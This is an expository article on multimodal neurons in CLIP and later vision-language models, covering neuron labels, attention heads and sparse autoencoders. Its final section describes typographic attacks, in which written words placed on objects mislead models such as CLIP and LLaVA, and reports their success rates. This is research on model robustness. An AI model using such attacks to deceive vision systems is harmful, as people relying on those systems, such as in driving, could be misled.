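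The Trump neuron's precision is strong evidence about what its highest activations mean, but it does not show that CLIP needs this neuron to recognize Trump, or that no other neurons carry the same information. This is one reason for caution about the label "Trump neuron". *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023), a critical review of the wider literature, concluded that networks probably learn some human concepts, but that the evidence for single units representing them is very weak.

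### Conjoined neurons and foreign words

Polysemantic neurons in InceptionV1 respond to things with no obvious connection. Neuron 4e:55, for example, responds to cats and cars. In CLIP, the things a polysemantic neuron responds to often seem related. One neuron responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip. Others respond to Christmas and "ass", or to actors and velociraptors. Goh and colleagues called these neurons conjoined. Their topics overlap superficially in one facet, such as the spelling of a word, but extend to separate sets of images.

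A conjoined neuron therefore falls between a neuron that responds to two things because they share a simple feature, as the shark's mouth and the baseball's stitching did in InceptionV1, and a neuron that detects two things independently. The Philadelphia neuron seems to respond to the letters "Phil" that the written words share, but a photograph of the Philippines does not contain those letters.

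The researchers offered possible explanations. The network may have confused the words early in training and never fully separated them. It may still fail to tell them apart in some cases, such as very large lettering. Combining topics that already overlap may also be an efficient way to fit more of them into a limited number of neurons. The researchers also said the examples might be coincidences, since any two topics have many facets that could happen to overlap. Settling this would require comparing the number of such overlaps with the number expected by chance, or following a neuron through training to see whether the topics began as one.

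CLIP can also read a little in other languages, although OpenAI had filtered the training data to be in English. A "positivity" neuron responds to images of "Thank You", "Merci", "Danke" and "Gracias", and to the Indonesian "Selamat". The researchers found no case in which CLIP connected a word in a non-Latin script with its meaning, though it can recognize Chinese or Arabic writing, which activates the neuron for the corresponding region. One possible explanation is that more text in the Latin alphabet slipped through the filter. Another, which the researchers found more exciting, is that a model that already knows an alphabet may need less data to learn another language that uses it.

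### Why captions would produce such neurons

A network that only has to assign photographs to one of 1,000 ImageNet classes can do well by recognizing shapes and textures. People who write internet captions also draw on cultural knowledge. A caption for a stadium photo may name the sport, the team or a player, and one for a photo of a politician's speech may depend on who is speaking and what they usually talk about. To match pictures with captions like these, an image encoder has to recognize these subjects too.

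Goh and colleagues argued that CLIP's text and image encoders each influence what the other learns. Language models readily learn topic features, because words about the same subject occur together. The image vector has to match the text vector, so either the text encoder must give up these features or the image encoder must develop counterparts. They called this "inverse grounding". The vision model gains some of the abstractions of language, whereas researchers often hope that connecting a language model to images will give its words a firmer basis in the world.

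A comparison with an earlier version of the model supports this account. That version learned to produce captions word by word, instead of matching whole captions with images, and its features seemed quite similar. This suggests that the contrastive objective is not essential and that learning from captions matters more. But the comparison was informal and involved two models from the same company. A controlled test would train the same image encoder on the same pictures with captions and with plain class labels, then count the multimodal neurons in each.

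### Multimodal neurons in other models

CLIP's two encoders were trained together, so the image encoder could adapt to language from the start. In *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*, Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023) asked whether similar neurons appear when vision and language are learned separately. They connected GPT-J, a language model trained only on text, to an image encoder trained only on images. A single linear layer, trained on captioned images, turned the encoder's output into inputs for GPT-J. The combined model could write captions even though GPT-J's weights stayed fixed.

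The researchers first checked whether the linear layer had already translated the images into words. The words closest to its outputs matched the images no better than words chosen from random vectors, so the translation seemed to happen inside GPT-J. To find where, they used attribution to estimate each neuron's contribution to a noun in the caption. They also decoded the words that each neuron makes more likely. One neuron in layer 14 is active where a picture shows a horse and makes words such as "horses", "racing" and "ponies" more likely.

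They then disabled 6,400 of the highest-scoring neurons, about 1.4% of the neurons of this kind in GPT-J, and the probability of the noun fell by 80% on average. Disabling the same number of random neurons from the same layers made little difference. This is causal evidence, which dataset examples cannot provide. But because thousands of neurons were disabled at once, it does not show that any one of them is essential. "Multimodal" also has a different meaning here. A CLIP neuron responds to a picture of a thing and a picture of its name, while a GPT-J neuron responds to a picture and adds a related word to the output.

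More recent studies of larger vision-language models call neurons multimodal if they respond to both image and text inputs. In *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025) examined 352,256 neurons in LLaVA 1.5, which passes images through a CLIP encoder to a language model. For each neuron, they took the 50 examples that activated it most from a set of 23,000 images with descriptions. They counted an example as multimodal if the neuron was highly active at more than four positions in the image and more than two in the text. This rule does not require the image and text to concern the same thing, but Xu and colleagues observed that they usually did, as with a neuron that responded to doughnuts in both. They found the same types of neuron in another model, InternVL 2.5.

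The number of multimodal features researchers find depends heavily on how they define "multimodal". In *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models*, Lanza, Lee and Wermter (2026) applied a sparse autoencoder to LLaVA-NeXT and studied 5,000 of the features it had learned. Another model described what each feature responded to, once from images and once from text, and the feature counted as multimodal if the two descriptions were similar enough. They found 132 multimodal features, compared with 2,291 for text alone and 470 for images alone. The multimodal count rose to 223 with a looser similarity threshold and fell to 23 with a stricter one. Multimodal features may therefore be a small minority in the layer studied.

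Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons*, extended the search to sound. They gave three audio-language models recordings, such as an angry voice, and separately gave them sentences, such as "The speaker feels angry". For each label, they ranked neurons by how much more active they were for that label than for the others, once for sound and once for text. They then looked for neurons near the top of both rankings. For emotions, animal sounds and spoken languages, the top neurons for sound and text overlapped significantly more when the sound and the text had the same label. Comparing whole activation vectors hardly revealed this connection, because most of the similarity between the vectors was unrelated to the label.

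Lin and colleagues also changed the activations of the shared neurons, using only differences measured from text. In Qwen2.5-Omni, this could make the model report a happy speaker for every silent recording, up from 20% without the change. Changing the most effective set of random neurons produced that answer for 45%. Across the three models, changing the shared neurons raised the rate of the intended answer significantly more than changing random ones for 42 of 72 labels. The effect was weakest in DeSTA2.5-Audio, perhaps because that model also receives a written transcript of the speech, which can still indicate the original answer.

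## How CLIP combines its neurons, and what single neurons leave out

Each of CLIP's outputs depends on thousands of neurons, so describing single ones, such as the Spider-Man neuron or the Trump neuron, explains only part of what the network does. Goh and colleagues also studied how the neurons work together, starting with a classifier restricted enough that a person can read all of it.

### Three neurons per class

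The classifier is a linear probe that sorts ImageNet photographs using the activations of CLIP's neurons. An ordinary probe has a weight for every neuron in each class, or about 2,560 weights per class for a network like RN50x4. Goh and colleagues used a sparse probe, in which almost all the weights are zero. Each class has three neurons with nonzero weights on average, and its score is the weighted sum of their activations.

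The probe's top five guesses included the right class for 56.4% of images. That is poor by modern standards, since a single InceptionV1 network reaches about 90%, but it is far better than random guessing, which would succeed for only 0.5%. A few neurons per class evidently carry a lot of the information, though far from all of it.

The probe's weights also partly follow the hierarchy of WordNet, the database from which ImageNet takes its classes. WordNet arranges English words in a tree, with "Labrador retriever" under "canine" and "canine" under "mammal". CLIP was never given this tree, yet one neuron for birds supports "bald eagle", "magpie", "albatross" and "American robin". Another, for string instruments, supports the guitars, "violin", "cello" and "banjo". Some neurons group classes in ways that WordNet does not, such as an underwater neuron that supports a range of classes connected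 with water.

Goh and colleagues suggested that such hierarchies may be a universal feature of learning systems. A more ordinary explanation is that people write "bird" or "dog" in captions more often than they name the species or breed, so training favors neurons for these broader groups. The restriction to three neurons also contributes, because a class with no neuron of its own has to be represented by broader ones.

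### From a sentence to a set of weights

A probe's weights are fixed once its training ends. In zero-shot classification, CLIP has no such weights, and the user's text takes their place. Goh and colleagues showed how this works by simplifying the last steps of the network until they could write the logit as one short formula.

The last convolutional layer produces an activation vector xᵢ at each position i of the image. CLIP then gives each position an attention weight Aᵢ, with all the weights adding up to 1, and computes the image vector

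y = WₒWᵥ(A₁x₁ + A₂x₂ + …)

where Wₒ and Wᵥ are matrices that stay fixed after training. The difficulty is that the attention weights themselves depend on the image. Goh and colleagues avoided it by assuming that every position has the same activation vector, x_img. Since the attention weights add up to 1, the sum in brackets is then x_img whatever the individual weights are, and y is simply WₒWᵥx_img.

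The text encoder also ends by multiplying a vector, x_text, by a fixed matrix. Taking the dot product of the two results combines all the fixed matrices into a single one, W. With the scaling of both vectors included, the logit becomes

logit ≈ (x_img · W x_text) / (|x_img| |x_text|)

This approximation ignores where things are in the picture and how strongly CLIP attends to each place. It also simplifies the division, because CLIP divides by the lengths of the final vectors, after applying the fixed matrices. Goh and colleagues called the approximation "somewhat extreme", but thought it kept the most important part of the calculation.

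The useful part of the formula, W x_text, is a list with one number for each image neuron, so it plays the same role as the weights of a probe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are only three image neurons and that two numbers describe each text: (3, 4) for "I feel bored" and (0, 5) for "I feel outraged".

| Image neuron | Row of W | Weight for "bored" | Weight for "outraged" | Activation, photo A | Activation, photo B |
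|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed | (0.4, 0.2) | 2 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Grumpy | (0, 0.5) | 2 | 2.5 | 3 | 3 |
| Shocked | (−1, 0.5) | −1 | 2.5 | 0 | 4 |

The weight of the relaxed neuron for "bored" is 0.4 × 3 + 0.2 × 4 = 2. Photo A scores 2 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 14 for "bored". Both of its vectors have length 5, so the logit is 14/25 = 0.56, while photo B gets 0.08. For "outraged", the weights change but the photos' activations don't, and the order reverses, with 0.46 for photo A and 0.70 for photo B.

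The formula also works in reverse. Goh and colleagues chose one image neuron at a time and searched for the text that gives it the largest weight. The resulting strings were half-garbled, but the one for the shocked neuron contained "omg!" and the one for the happy neuron contained "smile". The researchers said they had picked their examples from a set of 28, so these examples show the method at its best.

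### Emotions as sums of neurons

CLIP has dozens of neurons for emotions and mental states. The happiness neuron responds to smiles and to the written word "joy", and the surprise neuron responds even when most of a face is hidden. English has many more words for emotions than CLIP has emotion neurons, but CLIP can also recognize some of the more obscure emotions. Goh and colleagues used W x_text to find which neurons CLIP combines to do this.

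They took their words from research on the feeling wheel, a chart for naming emotions that dates from 1982. They put each word into three sentences, such as "i am feeling" followed by the word, and calculated the weights that each sentence gives to the image neurons. They then trained a sparse classifier to tell the emotion words apart from these weights, using as few neurons as possible. The neurons it selected form short sums:

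| Emotion | Neurons |
|---|---|
| Jealous | success + grumpy |
| Bored | relaxed + grumpy |
| Intimate | soft smile + heart − sick |
| Interested | question mark + heart |
| Inquisitive | question mark + shocked |
| Surprised | celebration + shocked |

Some of these sums are close to how a person might explain the word. For example, jealousy is displeasure at success, and boredom is a displeased kind of calm. Other sums contain objects or time periods, such as lightning for "powerful", painting for "creative" and the years 2000 to 2012 for "embarrassed". Some sums also contain concerning associations with groups of people.

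The sums are simpler than the calculation they describe. The classifier selected neurons that distinguish one emotion word from the others on the list, so it could leave out a neuron that supports many of them equally. Goh and colleagues also removed neurons that respond to bigrams (pairs of neighbouring letters or words) by hand, and they could see what remained. Removing these neurons is reasonable if the aim is to find meanings, because they may react to the spelling of "jealous", but they still contribute to CLIP's logit.

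The researchers did test the sums on the full network, without the simplifications. They gave CLIP a blank image, raised the activation of the top neuron in each sum, and confirmed that the logit for the emotion word rose. This is causal evidence that the neuron contributes to the word's logit. The test covers only one neuron per sum, so for "jealous" it leaves either the "success" or the "grumpy" neuron untested. It also doesn't show that a photograph of a jealous person would activate both neurons.

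#### The mental illness neuron

One neuron in several of these sums responds to a broad category of mental states. It responds most strongly to images of words: names of negative states such as "depression" and "anxiety", words about treatment such as "therapy", and insults such as "psycho". It responds more weakly to drugs and to sad or stressed faces. Goh and colleagues labelled images across its full activation range, as they had for the Trump neuron, and found sport, exercise and music events at the negative end of that range.

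The "mental illness" neuron contributes to "stressed", "anxious" and "mad". Goh and colleagues suggested that CLIP uses it to separate healthy from unhealthy versions of an emotion. However, its weaker activations cover ordinary sadness, and people often say "depressed" when they don't mean an illness, so the label fits its strongest responses better than its typical ones. The researchers also warned that emotion neurons respond to cues in an image, which may not reflect what anyone in it feels.

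#### An atlas of emotion words

To see all the words together, the researchers arranged their weight vectors on a map and coloured it using non-negative matrix factorization. This method approximates each vector by adding a few shared patterns, called factors, without subtracting any. With two factors, the result roughly matched valence (unpleasant to pleasant) and arousal (calm to excited), two axes that psychologists use for mood. With seven, it nearly matched a standard list of happy, surprised, sad, bad, disgusted, fearful and angry, but "disgusted" was replaced by a group about affection, which included "loving" and "valued" but also "lonely" and "insignificant".

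The map may mostly reflect how people use emotion words in captions, rather than a structure of human emotion that the vision network learned. Each vector comes from a sentence and the fixed matrix W, without any photograph. If the text encoder already represents "furious" and "angry" similarly, their weights on the image neurons will be similar too. The words also came from a tradition that already sorts them into groups, and Goh and colleagues gave no measure of how closely the factors matched the psychologists' categories.

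### The missing San Francisco neuron

OpenAI could explain emotions in CLIP as sums of named neurons, but it found no such explanation for how CLIP recognises San Francisco. Its researchers ran their own photos through CLIP and noticed that it could often tell when a photo came from the city, and sometimes even from a neighbourhood such as Twin Peaks. They searched for a San Francisco neuron and didn't find one. Attribution didn't show the city to be a sum of meaningful parts such as "California" and "city" either, although CLIP does have a neuron for the West Coast of the United States.

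The observation about the photos is an anecdote, but CLIP's developers had separately shown that CLIP can identify precisely where photographs were taken. OpenAI concluded that this information must be somewhere in the activations, as a direction or as some more complicated shape.

A direction in a layer can distinguish things that no single neuron does. Suppose one neuron responds to fog, which is common in San Francisco and London, and another responds to steep streets, which are common in San Francisco and Lisbon. Neither neuron identifies a city on its own. If each has an activation of 1 when its feature is present and 0 otherwise, their sum, which is a direction in the layer, is 2 for San Francisco and 1 for the other two cities, so a threshold of 1.5 picks out San Francisco. Both parts of this sum have obvious names, but OpenAI looked for parts like these without success. A real direction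 could instead combine small amounts from hundreds of neurons, each of which mostly responds to something else.

The approximate logit supports this. When a user types "a photo taken in San Francisco", W x_text is a direction across the image neurons, and CLIP recognizes the city by measuring how far an image's activations point in that direction. To the extent that the approximation holds, every sentence a user can type has a direction, so a layer of 2,560 neurons can distinguish far more than 2,560 things. It is still unknown whether the direction for San Francisco breaks down into parts that a person would understand.

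Directions may not be enough to describe what the layer represents either. A city's neighbourhoods might lie along a curved surface, or manifold, in the layer, where moving a short distance corresponds to moving across the city. OpenAI mentioned this possibility but did not test it.

### From neurons to attention heads

Later researchers looked for units other than single neurons in the vision-transformer versions of CLIP, where the output is a sum of contributions from the layers. The neurons in these models sit in blocks between the attention layers. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, measured how much each part contributes directly to the final image vector. When they replaced the direct contributions of all the neuron blocks in an OpenCLIP model, ViT-L/14, with their averages, ImageNet accuracy fell only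 from 75.25% to 74.12%. Most of the direct contribution came from the last four attention layers.

They therefore described attention heads instead of neurons. A head's output lies in the space that CLIP shares between images and text, so they could compare it with sentences. Their algorithm starts with 3,498 descriptions, mostly written by ChatGPT, and picks the one whose direction accounts for the most variation in the head's output. It then subtracts that part and repeats the search on what is left. With 60 descriptions per head, the reconstructed outputs still gave 72.77% accuracy.

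Several heads specialize in a property such as colour, shape or number. For one head, the top five descriptions were all of places, from the Arizona desert to Seoul. For a photograph of the Eiffel Tower, another head's output pointed most strongly towards "Photo taken in Paris, France", and the patches responsible were those showing the tower. A head like these might represent San Francisco. Heads can output a different direction for every city, so the network could handle location in one component without having a neuron for any particular place. However, this evidence comes from a different CLIP model, and nobody seems to have traced San Francisco through RN50x4.

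The researchers tested their labels by removing heads as CLIP classified photographs of waterbirds and landbirds pasted onto backgrounds of water or land. A classifier can misidentify these birds if it relies on the background. When the researchers replaced the outputs of the location heads with averages, accuracy on the worst-affected combination of bird and background rose from 47.7% to 72.9%. Removing ten random heads raised it to 57.7% at best. Other heads had no single clear role, and the researchers thought some might make sense only in combination.

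Neurons can still matter even though the neuron blocks contribute little directly, because later attention heads use their output. In *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024) traced each neuron's effect on the image vector through these later heads and called it the neuron's second-order effect. Disabling a neuron is a poor way to measure its role because many neurons encode the same thing, so others make up for the loss.

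In CLIP's ViT-B/32 version, each neuron's second-order effect was significant for fewer than 2% of images, and a single direction described it well. But many of those directions combined unrelated things. One neuron's direction pointed towards both "yacht" and "cabriolet", a type of car.

The researchers used such overlaps to test CLIP, much as Carter and colleagues had with the baseball and the shark. They found words that shared neurons with the wrong class, then had an image generator draw the right class together with the things those words named. When CLIP had to tell dogs from deer, about 23 of 100 generated images fooled it, compared with fewer than one when the words came from random neurons. In four other tasks, between 5 and 8 of 100 images fooled it, so the overlaps are real but usually too weak to change CLIP's answer.

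### Splitting a neuron by attention head

These methods don't apply to RN50x4 and the other convolutional versions, because each block in a ResNet replaces negative values with zero after adding its contribution, so the output is no longer a sum over layers. In *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, Bu and Gandelsman (2025) found a way to decompose the last step of RN50x16, a larger relative of the network in the Microscope.

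The attention step that Goh and colleagues simplified away consists of 48 separate heads in this network. Each head has its own attention weights and its own fixed matrix. The contribution of one neuron through one head is

(a₁z₁ + a₂z₂ + …) w

where zᵢ is the neuron's activation at position i, aᵢ is the head's attention to that position, and w is a fixed vector that belongs to this pair of neuron and head. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 10 at one position and 0 everywhere else. A head that puts 0.9 of its attention on that position adds 9 times its vector w to the output, and a head that puts 0.1 there adds 1 times a different vector. The same neuron can therefore contribute different things to the image vector through different heads.

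The main example is neuron 624, which responds to butterflies. The ImageNet photographs for which the pair of neuron 624 and head 21 contributes most tend to show clothing with butterflies on it. Head 21 on its own has no obvious connection with butterflies or clothing, and its top descriptions are "slr", "vantage" and "jetta". Bu and Gandelsman also described each component as a weighted sum of common English words. For the neuron, the largest weights were for "wings" (1.73), "butterfly" (1.69) and "kite" (1.20). For the pair, the top words were "butterfly" (2.64), "roses" (−1.17) and "grizzlies" (0.91).

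So the pair's description focuses more on butterflies, but it doesn't mention clothing. Bu and Gandelsman acknowledged that their word lists miss such finer distinctions. The pair's direction was also much closer to "butterfly" than to "butterfly clothing". The interpretation "butterfly clothing" depends on people looking at the top photographs, as neuron labels did in 2021, and at least one of those photographs doesn't fit.

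#### What the numbers show

Bu and Gandelsman tested how many directions each component needs. They replaced every contribution with its best approximation along a fixed number of directions and measured zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet:

| Components and directions | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original network | 70.7% |
| Neuron-head pairs, one direction each | 70.7% |
| Neurons, one direction each | 66.9% |
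| Neurons, two directions each | 69.0% |
| Neurons, four directions each | 70.0% |

The result for pairs follows from the formula, although they present it as a finding. A pair's contribution is always some number multiplied by the same vector w, so one direction must be enough. The figures for neurons are more informative. If every position in an image had the same activations, as Goh and colleagues assumed, a neuron would also need only one direction. The loss of 3.8 points is a rough measure of the error this assumption introduces. The full error is probably larger, because in this experiment attention could still affect how strongly each neuron contributed.

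When the researchers kept a fixed 20% of the pairs and replaced the rest with averages, accuracy fell by only about 5 points. But this layer has about 3,000 neurons with 48 pairs each, almost 150,000 pairs in total, so 20% is still nearly 30,000. Accuracy was almost 38 points higher when they kept the top 10% of pairs than when they kept the top 10% of neurons. Part of this advantage is automatic, since keeping a neuron means keeping all of its pairs, useful or not.

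Pairs also did better at a practical task, outlining the objects in a photograph. The score is the overlap between the predicted and true outlines, where 100% is perfect. Maps from neurons alone scored 16.5%, maps from heads alone 24.7%, and maps from both combined 26.2%. The best comparable method for a vision transformer scored 40.1%.

The pairs are still polysemantic, although many are less so than whole neurons. The search for finer concepts within neurons covered only six of them. ChatGPT proposed candidates, and the researchers checked a few by eye. The method also applies only to the last layer, so it cannot explain how the butterfly neuron came to detect butterflies.

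### Sparse autoencoders on CLIP

Sparse autoencoders, which Fel and colleagues applied to DINOv2, use a dictionary of directions, usually called features, as the units of analysis instead of the network's own components. Each feature should have one meaning, and a concept such as San Francisco could in principle have its own feature even if it has no neuron.

Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, examined how often this works. They trained a dictionary of 65,536 features on a late layer of CLIP's ViT-L/14-336 and scored each feature for interpretability and steerability. They used CLIP-Dissect to label each feature and measure how well the label fitted, which gave the interpretability score. To score steerability, they gave a white image to LLaVA, a model that uses this CLIP encoder to answer questions about pictures.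 They set the feature to a fixed activation, asked LLaVA to describe the image in one word, and compared the answer with the label.

Only 18.84% of the features scored above average on both interpretability and steerability, while 36.26% scored below average on both. The averages are those of this one dictionary, so these figures don't measure how many features are good in absolute terms. About 39% of the features were above average in interpretability and 44% in steerability. If the two scores were unrelated, about 17% would be above average in both, which is close to the actual figure. A clear label is therefore weak evidence that a feature controls the model's output.

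The dictionary also had gaps. CLIP-Dissect matched features to 96.3% of a list of 1,197 visual concepts, but it found no match for 27% of the concepts in one larger list and 45% in another. Both larger lists were related to ImageNet, and the autoencoder had been trained on ImageNet photographs. Some of the missing concepts may have features under another name, because each feature gets only one label and Yan and colleagues had found CLIP-Dissect's labels unstable. Others may be spread over several features, which would repeat the San Francisco problem at a larger scale.

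Kulkarni and colleagues proposed removing the features with the lowest scores and adding new ones trained to match concepts the user chooses. They reported average gains of 32.1% in interpretability and 14.5% in steerability. Some improvement is unsurprising, because they selected the discarded features by these scores and trained the new ones for both properties. The change also gives up part of the original appeal of sparse autoencoders, which was that researchers could find out what the network represents without choosing the concepts in advance.

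A feature's label can be correct without specifying what the feature responds to. Ro, Choi and Kim (2026) point out in *Beyond Semantics* that a feature called "dog" might respond to a patch of fur or to evidence from the whole animal. To tell these apart, they cut two overlapping crops from the same image, shifted by one patch. The pixels in the overlap are identical, so a feature that depends on local content should still activate at the same place in the image, while one that depends on the wider image may move, even to a patch with nothing relevant in it.

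Ro and colleagues measured this movement for features from three CLIP encoders and found a large group that stayed in place and smaller groups that moved. Removing the stable features mainly affected fine spatial detail, while removing the others affected information about the scene as a whole. For some features the location is close to arbitrary, which is a problem for anyone who labels features by where they are active. This may also help explain why participants in Colin and colleagues' study understood features better when the features were active in a small, well-defined area.

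Showing that a feature has a single meaning doesn't show that it matters to the network, which needs a separate test. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) tests this in CLIP and two other models by comparing scores for how well features keep to a single meaning with the accuracy a classifier loses when the most relevant features are deleted.

### The case for and against the neuron

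Neurons have a practical advantage over all these alternatives because they are part of the network itself, so everyone who studies RN50x4 finds the same neuron 244. The features of a sparse autoencoder depend on the training images, the size of the dictionary and often the training run. As in InceptionV1, individual neurons also seem easier to interpret than random directions, though Goh and colleagues described this as an impression and gave no measurements. A plausible reason is that the network sets negative activations to zero separately for each neuron, which treats neurons differently from other directions.

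The sparse probe and the blank-image test are further evidence that neurons are useful units. The probe would not reach 56.4% accuracy with three neurons per class if the information were spread evenly over all directions. In the blank-image test, raising a single neuron's activation moved the logit of the expected word.

However, the probe's shortfall in accuracy and the San Francisco case show that much of what CLIP represents cannot be read from a few neurons at a time. Even the 76% of neurons that looked interpretable in the 2021 sample may each affect the output in several ways through different heads, as neuron 624 does. An inventory of neurons can therefore show that CLIP represents a concept, but a concept's absence from the inventory is only weak evidence that CLIP does not represent it. This is a serious weakness when checking a model for an unwanted ability.

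The alternatives solve only some of these problems. The results so far favour using neurons to find and name candidates, then testing directions or paths through the network to determine what CLIP can recognize.

Another option is to train a network whose neurons are easier to interpret from the start. *Sparse CLIP* (2026) describes a version of CLIP with a much larger output vector, trained so that most entries are zero for any given input. The paper reports that the entries are about as interpretable as the features of a sparse autoencoder and apply to both images and text, and that the model remains competitive on other tasks. If that holds up, a single entry would be a reasonable unit of study in such a model, though studying existing CLIP models would still require the other methods.

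## Typographic attacks on CLIP

If a neuron in CLIP responds both to an object and to the object's written name, the written name alone should activate it. Goh and colleagues used this to mislead the network in what they called a typographic attack. They attached a label with one object's name written on it to a different object, and CLIP often classified the photograph by the word.

The researchers' best-known example is a Granny Smith apple. In zero-shot classification, CLIP identified it correctly until they attached a paper label reading "iPod". CLIP then classified it as an iPod with near certainty.

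Another example started from neuron 1330, which OpenAI calls the finance neuron. It responds to pictures of piggy banks and to the string "$$$". When the researchers wrote "$$$" over a photograph of a dog, CLIP classified the photograph as a piggy bank.

A simplified calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose the logit for "dog" is the activation of a dog neuron and the logit for "piggy bank" is the activation of the finance neuron. The photograph gives the dog neuron an activation of 5, and the written "$$$" gives the finance neuron an activation of 8. Softmax turns these logits into probabilities of about 5% for "dog" and 95% for "piggy bank", although the dog neuron is as active as it was without the text. The network can therefore give a confident wrong answer even when it detects the dog.

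According to the article's credits, Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, was the first to notice that it was learning to read. He proposed the attacks after the team discovered that CLIP was using text to classify images, and Chelsea Voss then tested them.

### How often the attacks worked

Labelling objects by hand is slow, so the researchers also wrote a program that adds the attack text to an image eight times, always in the same font and at the same arbitrarily chosen positions. They applied it to 1,000 ImageNet validation images and classified the results with a linear probe on CLIP's activations. Without the added text, the probe classified 74.2% of the images correctly, which made it much more accurate than the probe with three neurons per class. An attack succeeded if the target class became the probe's top choice, excluding images the probe had already assigned to that class.

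In one example, the top class for a photograph of a chihuahua was "Chihuahua", with a probability of 17.5%, followed by other dog breeds. After the program added the word "pizza" to the photograph, the probability of "pizza" was 83.7% and "Chihuahua" fell to 1.5%. "Pretzel" and "broccoli" also entered the top four. The word seems to have activated neurons for food in general, as one would expect if CLIP's neurons represent topics.

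The success rates varied widely between attack texts:

| Attack text | Target class | Pixels changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "trash" | Waste container | 7.59% | 95.4% |
| "shark" | Great white shark | 8.33% | 62.2% |
| "meow" | Siamese cat | 8.44% | 46.5% |
| "$$$" | Piggy bank | 6.99% | 36.4% |

Goh and colleagues put their most successful attacks at 97%, slightly above the rate they list for "trash".

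The researchers found the texts for the waste container, the Siamese cat and the piggy bank by looking through CLIP's neurons for ones that seemed sensitive to particular words. The neuron for waste containers, for example, also responds to "trash", "waste" and "garbage". For other targets, they searched all the ImageNet class names for short ones that worked as attacks on their own. This search produced "shark", "pizza", "iPod", "rifle", "radio" and "library".

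The texts found through neurons are better evidence that the researchers understood the network than those found by searching class names, because "meow" and "$$$" do not name the classes they favour. The prediction that they would work could easily have failed, as could the prediction that a baseball would change InceptionV1's answer from whale to shark. The success rates are a poor measure of how vulnerable CLIP is to an arbitrary word, because the search through class names kept only the ones that worked.

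### Patches, invisible changes and the Stroop effect

Goh and colleagues considered their best typographic attacks competitive with adversarial patches such as the toaster sticker, although the two studies attacked different models. An attacker needs a computer to design such a patch, but a typographic attack requires only pen and paper and no access to the network. Goh and colleagues remarked that even a six-year-old could carry one out. However, they expected typographic attacks to work only on models with multimodal neurons, which they considered a weakness compared with patches.

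Many other attacks change an image's pixels too slightly for a person to notice. In *Pixels still beat text*, Stanislav Fort compared these attacks with handwritten text, using CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Fort wrote the class names on stickers by hand and added pictures of the stickers to the photographs. The Alignment Newsletter, a weekly summary of AI safety research, reported that stickers with the correct name raised CLIP's zero-shot accuracy from 87.37% to 100%.

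Fort found that invisible pixel changes could still make CLIP choose a wrong class when the picture contained a sticker naming the correct one. Adding a new sticker restored the right answer, and another round of pixel changes made it wrong again. Written words therefore strongly influence CLIP's answer, but they do not override everything else in an image. Fort also tried changing only the sticker or only the rest of the picture, but the results showed no clear pattern.

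The typographic attacks reminded Goh and colleagues of the Stroop effect, in which people are slower and make more mistakes when they name the colour of a word that spells a different colour, such as "green" written in red. Goh and colleagues showed CLIP such words and had it choose a colour to complete the phrase "my favorite word, written in the color". Its error rate was very high. They noted that CLIP, unlike a person, cannot slow down for a harder case. The comparison with people therefore covers only errors, not reaction times.

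In *Reading ≠ Seeing*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested 15 newer vision-language models on the font, size, style and colour of written words. The models recognized colour almost perfectly but were poor at recognizing font style. The study did not include colour names written in a different colour, so it does not show whether these models still have a Stroop effect.

### Handwritten notes on everyday objects

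The 2021 experiments tested one family of models, using words the researchers had chosen. *SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) tested 111 models on a much more varied set of photographs. Nine people with different phones photographed objects indoors and outdoors, each beside a sticky note with an unrelated English word or phrase written on it. The 1,162 photographs include 660 different objects and 206 attack texts. Some of the texts, such as "pedestrian" and "no left turn", would matter for a self-driving car.

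The researchers made two more versions of each photograph. In one, they covered the writing with the colour of the note. In the other, they put the same word back digitally in a standard font. Any difference in accuracy between the versions must therefore come from the writing, not the object or the scene.

Ninety-nine of the models have the same two-encoder design as CLIP. They had to choose between two labels, the object and the word on the note, such as "clock" and "taxi" for a clock beside a note that reads "taxi". Guessing would score 50%, so a model that scores lower chooses the word more often than the object.

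The handwritten notes lowered the accuracy of these 99 models by an average of 26 percentage points, a figure that some later writers give as 26%. Digital text lowered it by 36 points. The table shows some of the results, including several for large vision-language models such as LLaVA:

| Model | Writing covered | Handwritten note | Digital text |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP RN50 (OpenAI) | 97.76% | 36.61% | 22.39% |
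| CLIP ViT-L/14-336 (OpenAI) | 99.22% | 33.85% | 26.44% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 (LAION-2B) | 98.71% | 69.16% | 52.28% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | 99.22% | 81.40% | 75.45% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 7B | 97.50% | 58.43% | 61.45% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34B | 98.97% | 84.85% | 85.11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.31% | 91.13% | 90.28% |
| GPT-4o | 99.48% | 96.82% | 94.58% |

OpenAI's original CLIP models did much worse than the others, whatever their size. Across all 99 models, size had no noticeable relationship with robustness. Larger notes hurt performance more than smaller ones.

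Westerhoff and colleagues concluded that digital text is a reliable substitute for handwriting in research, which would save others from photographing sticky notes. Their figures support this better for CLIP-like models than for large vision-language models. Among CLIP-like models with over 90% accuracy on the covered notes, handwritten attacks succeeded on an average of 359 photographs, and digital attacks also succeeded on 341 of those. For the large models, digital attacks succeeded on only 201 of the 325 photographs where handwritten ones did. The overall success rates were still similar, so researchers can use digital text to estimate how often a large model fails, but it is less useful for predicting which photographs the model fails on.

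### Multimodal neurons or training on captions?

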